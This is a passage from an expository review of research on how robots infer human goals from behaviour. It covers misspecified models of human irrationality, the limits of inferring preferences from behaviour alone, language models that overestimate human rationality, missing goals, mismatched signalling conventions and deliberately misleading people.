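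Chan and colleagues compared robots that had a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with robots that always assumed a β of 10. The wrong model impaired the inference much more than the irrationality did. Some kinds of irrationality even improved the inference when the robot had the correct model. This can happen when a person's mistakes depend on what they want, because the mistakes then contain information about their goals.

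*More Than Irrational* (2025) models mistakes caused by imperfect memory. Its method infers the hidden features of a person's memory from their behaviour, but it assumes that both the person and the robot know how the environment works. The paper also acknowledges that its memory model is probably too simple to describe real people.

### How much a small error matters

No model of a person is perfect, so designers need to know whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

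An almost perfect model of a person can lead a robot to infer a completely wrong reward. Suppose a person can choose any number from 0 to 1, and what they want determines which numbers they like. The robot observes them choose 0.62. Suppose also that people with one unusual preference are strongly drawn to numbers within a tiny distance of 0.62, but the robot's model leaves this out and is otherwise correct. If the distance is small enough, the model is almost exactly right about everyone, yet it misses that choosing 0.62 is overwhelming evidence for the unusual preference. Hong and colleagues show that such a case exists for any set of observations when actions vary continuously.

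These cases are contrived because the person's quirk has to coincide with exactly the actions the robot happened to see. Hong and colleagues rule them out with an assumption called log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward increases, it can't become more attractive again as the reward increases further. Under this assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde{\theta}-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

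θ\* is the set of numbers that describe the true reward, and θ̃ is the robot's estimate of them. *D* is the average mismatch between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, in the situations the person encounters. The constant *c* is larger when actions distinguish more sharply between rewards. Halving the mismatch halves the largest possible average error.

The formula limits how large the error can be, but the error can still rise within that limit when the model improves. The formula is therefore compatible with the nine walks, where the better predictor was worse at inferring goals.

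Hong and colleagues tested the result with simulated people who planned too short a distance ahead or underestimated how often their movements would go wrong. They also used a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad and the robot infers where the pad is. Ten people played it, and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gradually changed the robot's model of the player from a near-perfect one to this program. The robot's estimates improved as its model did, and no small mismatch led to a large error. However, the robot was inferring the program's goal, and the program may not have reproduced everything the ten people did.

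The log-concavity assumption can fail even in simple navigation problems. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who uses the formula when the assumption is false could get a very bad inference without knowing it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes a more general approach and looks for the exact conditions under which each standard model of behaviour tolerates a given error.

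### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes

A robot can't learn both a person's goals and their mistakes from behaviour alone without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The robot sees only the behaviour *p(R)*.

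Any reward can explain any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. The woman who always walks to the café could want coffee and plan well, hate coffee and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she should, or want nothing and walk there by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere, so the robot can't decide between them by watching her in more places.

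The softmax rule makes this problem easy to miss. Its probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the value of each action, so reversing the signs of β and all the values leaves every probability the same. The observer concludes that the woman likes coffee because the modeller assumed that β is positive.

Scientists often choose the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs turns a program for someone who wants coffee and plans well into a program for someone who hates coffee and plans perversely, so the two are almost equally simple. The explanation that she walks by reflex is also close to the simplest possible, because it contains little more than a description of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't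 prove, that a realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is.

The robot therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wanted and where that person went wrong. But the agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

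Despite this result, a robot may still be able to infer people's goals, but its success depends on assumptions that observation can't fully check. People could add evidence by saying what they want, but the robot would still need to assume that they usually mean what they say.

Economists face a similar problem when they infer preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews results showing that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and how much they discount the future, even if the observer knows exactly how they act in every situation. The estimated reward can fit everything the person does and still give wrong predictions when circumstances change. Knowing one of the three can help. For example, if the serving player's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, researchers can use the player's choices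 to study their beliefs. Some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward that fits, so a robot may be able to help the person correctly without knowing which reward is correct.

### Language models that expect people to be too rational

Using a language model to predict behaviour also brings in assumptions about how people choose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tests these assumptions with 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain 5 dollars or a 50% chance of 10. A simple standard of rationality is to choose the gamble with the highest average payoff. People's choices correlated 0.48 with this standard. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the standard but only 0.61 with people's choices. Its predictions came closer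 to people's choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

A second test measured inferences instead of predictions. Someone chooses one of several bags of sweets, and an observer judges how strongly the choice suggests that the chooser likes a particular sweet. GPT-4o ranked 47 such choices much as people did, with a correlation of 0.97. People's rankings were also very close to those of a rational model. People and language models therefore interpret choices as if others were more rational than they are.

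How this affects a robot depends on its task. A robot that moves to show people its intentions has to predict what they will infer, and a language model may be good at this. A robot that infers someone's goal needs an accurate model of how people choose. If it gets its likelihoods from a language model that overestimates how rational people are, it will be overconfident in the same way as the robot that assumed a β of 2.

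Other researchers found a similar bias in games of strategy. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five language models play a game in which each player picks a number and the one closest to a fraction of the average wins. All except Llama chose lower numbers than people usually do, which makes sense only if the other players reason more deeply than people do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says the models often lost because they played "too smart". According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, the published version also included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

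Later work has mostly examined how language models make their own choices. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering were consistently more rational. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models choices between standard and premium products. Like people, all the models chose the premium product more often when the situation suggested a treat instead of a routine purchase. The theory the study tested explains this change in people as giving less weight to price and more to quality, but the models' weights changed this way in only 26% of the comparisons. Neither study asked the models to predict what people would do, so the bias that Liu and colleagues found may have grown or shrunk since.

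One possible remedy is to train language models on examples of imperfect reasoning. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains a model to predict the beliefs of simulated people who give too much or too little weight to evidence, or who believe what suits them. From this training, the model can learn only the kinds of error that researchers have already described mathematically.

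### When the true goal is missing

If the woman is going to a park that isn't on the robot's list of possible destinations, the robot may not detect the error. Suppose she goes straight on at the junction. That step is equally improbable for both destinations on the list, so the robot's belief stays at 50/50. If she later turns left to follow the path, the robot becomes nearly certain that she is going to the café.

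*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) deals with this by having the robot estimate how rational a person's action looks under the goals it knows. If the action looks irrational under all of them, the robot learns less from it. For example, suppose the robot allows for a β of either 2 or 0.1, and that going straight on makes the route to either the café or the library 4 steps longer than the best turn would. A person with a β of 0.1 is about 800 times as likely to go straight on as a person with a β of 2. The robot concludes that the goals it knows explain her movements badly, and after the left turn it gives the café a probability of only about 0.55.

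In Bobu and colleagues' experiments, people physically corrected a robot's movements. The method significantly reduced the robot's mistaken learning from corrections unrelated to its listed goals, and the robot still learned from the relevant ones. The method doesn't identify the missing goal. The robot also can't distinguish a careless person from one with an unlisted goal, but waiting or asking makes sense in either case.

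A robot can consider the right goals and still be wrong about the person's options. If builders have closed the right-hand path and the robot doesn't know, it will take every left turn as evidence that the person is going to the café, even when they are going to the library. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't properly assess the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging.

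In the worst case, the person takes the best available action for their real goal, but the robot ranks that action as the worst of their options for that goal. The robot then becomes more confident that the person has the opposite goal. Freedman and colleagues found that some errors about people's options do less harm than others, so designers who are unsure what a person could have done may be able to choose the safer error.

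### When the two sides use different conventions

People can signal sincerely and still be misunderstood. Suppose the woman raises her left hand for the café and her right hand for the library, and raises the correct hand 90% of the time. Her colleague expects the opposite convention. When she raises her left hand, the colleague gives the café a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. An observer who ignored her hands would have stayed at 0.5, so interpreting her gesture as a signal under the wrong convention is worse than ignoring it.

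The same action can also mean different things in similar tasks. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen task, waiting meant that the person wanted soup, but in one solution to Malik and colleagues' cooking game, it meant they wanted a sandwich. Each meaning can be calculated from the available recipes and what the robot already believes, but a person who hasn't done that calculation can't know it.

Lazarski and Fisac reduce this risk by starting from ordinary behaviour. They compare the resulting conventions to Schelling focal points, choices that people converge on without discussion because they stand out, such as meeting at noon. In the block game, a block at the side is the obvious signal for A because a block on top can never be part of A.

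When ordinary behaviour doesn't settle what a signal means, as with a raised hand, the colleague can infer the convention as well as the destination. If both conventions seem equally likely, the colleague learns nothing about the destination from the first raised hand. But if the woman raises her left hand and then goes into the café, the probability that left means café rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The next time she raises her left hand, the colleague can give the café a probability of 0.82. A robot should rely on an arbitrary signal only after seeing what followed it, unless the person has explained what it means.

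### When the person means to mislead

Suppose the woman is going to the library to collect a surprise for her colleague and wants the colleague to think she is going to the café. Belief-directed planning represents this with a negative κ. If κ is −10 instead of 10, she drifts left 47% of the time when she wants the library and 30% of the time when she wants the café. After she drifts left, the correct probability that she wants the café is 0.39. A literal observer assigns 0.58, and a pragmatic observer, who expects her to be helpful, makes a larger error by assigning 0.75.

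Milli and Dragan's theorem doesn't cover this situation, because it assumes that both sides share a payoff. Assistance games make the same assumption, so a robot that relies on one can't represent a person who benefits from its mistakes.

The colleague can allow for dishonesty by adding misleading actors to the model. If one signaller in four is trying to mislead, the probability of the café after a drift to the left is 0.66. If half are, it is 0.57. If the woman drifts left and then goes to the library, the colleague can raise the probability that she is misleading from 0.25 to 0.44. One such walk is weak evidence, since honest signallers sometimes take the same path.

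People already adjust how much they believe others in a similar way, by monitoring whether a source is reliable and what its motives are. Psychologists call this epistemic vigilance. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that people find scientific research less credible once they learn it was privately funded. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes vigilance as linking how much a listener should change their beliefs to the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. Both papers are about messages rather than movements, but an observer of movements can use the same information. If the colleague knows that the woman likes to plan surprises and that a birthday is coming up, the colleague should start with a higher prior that she is acting to mislead.

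A woman who expects this suspicion may try a double bluff and drift towards her real destination. If the colleague expects double bluffs too, each must again reason about the other's reasoning, this time to outguess the other. A robot can avoid the problem by waiting to see which door she goes through, but then it is too late to help her on the way.
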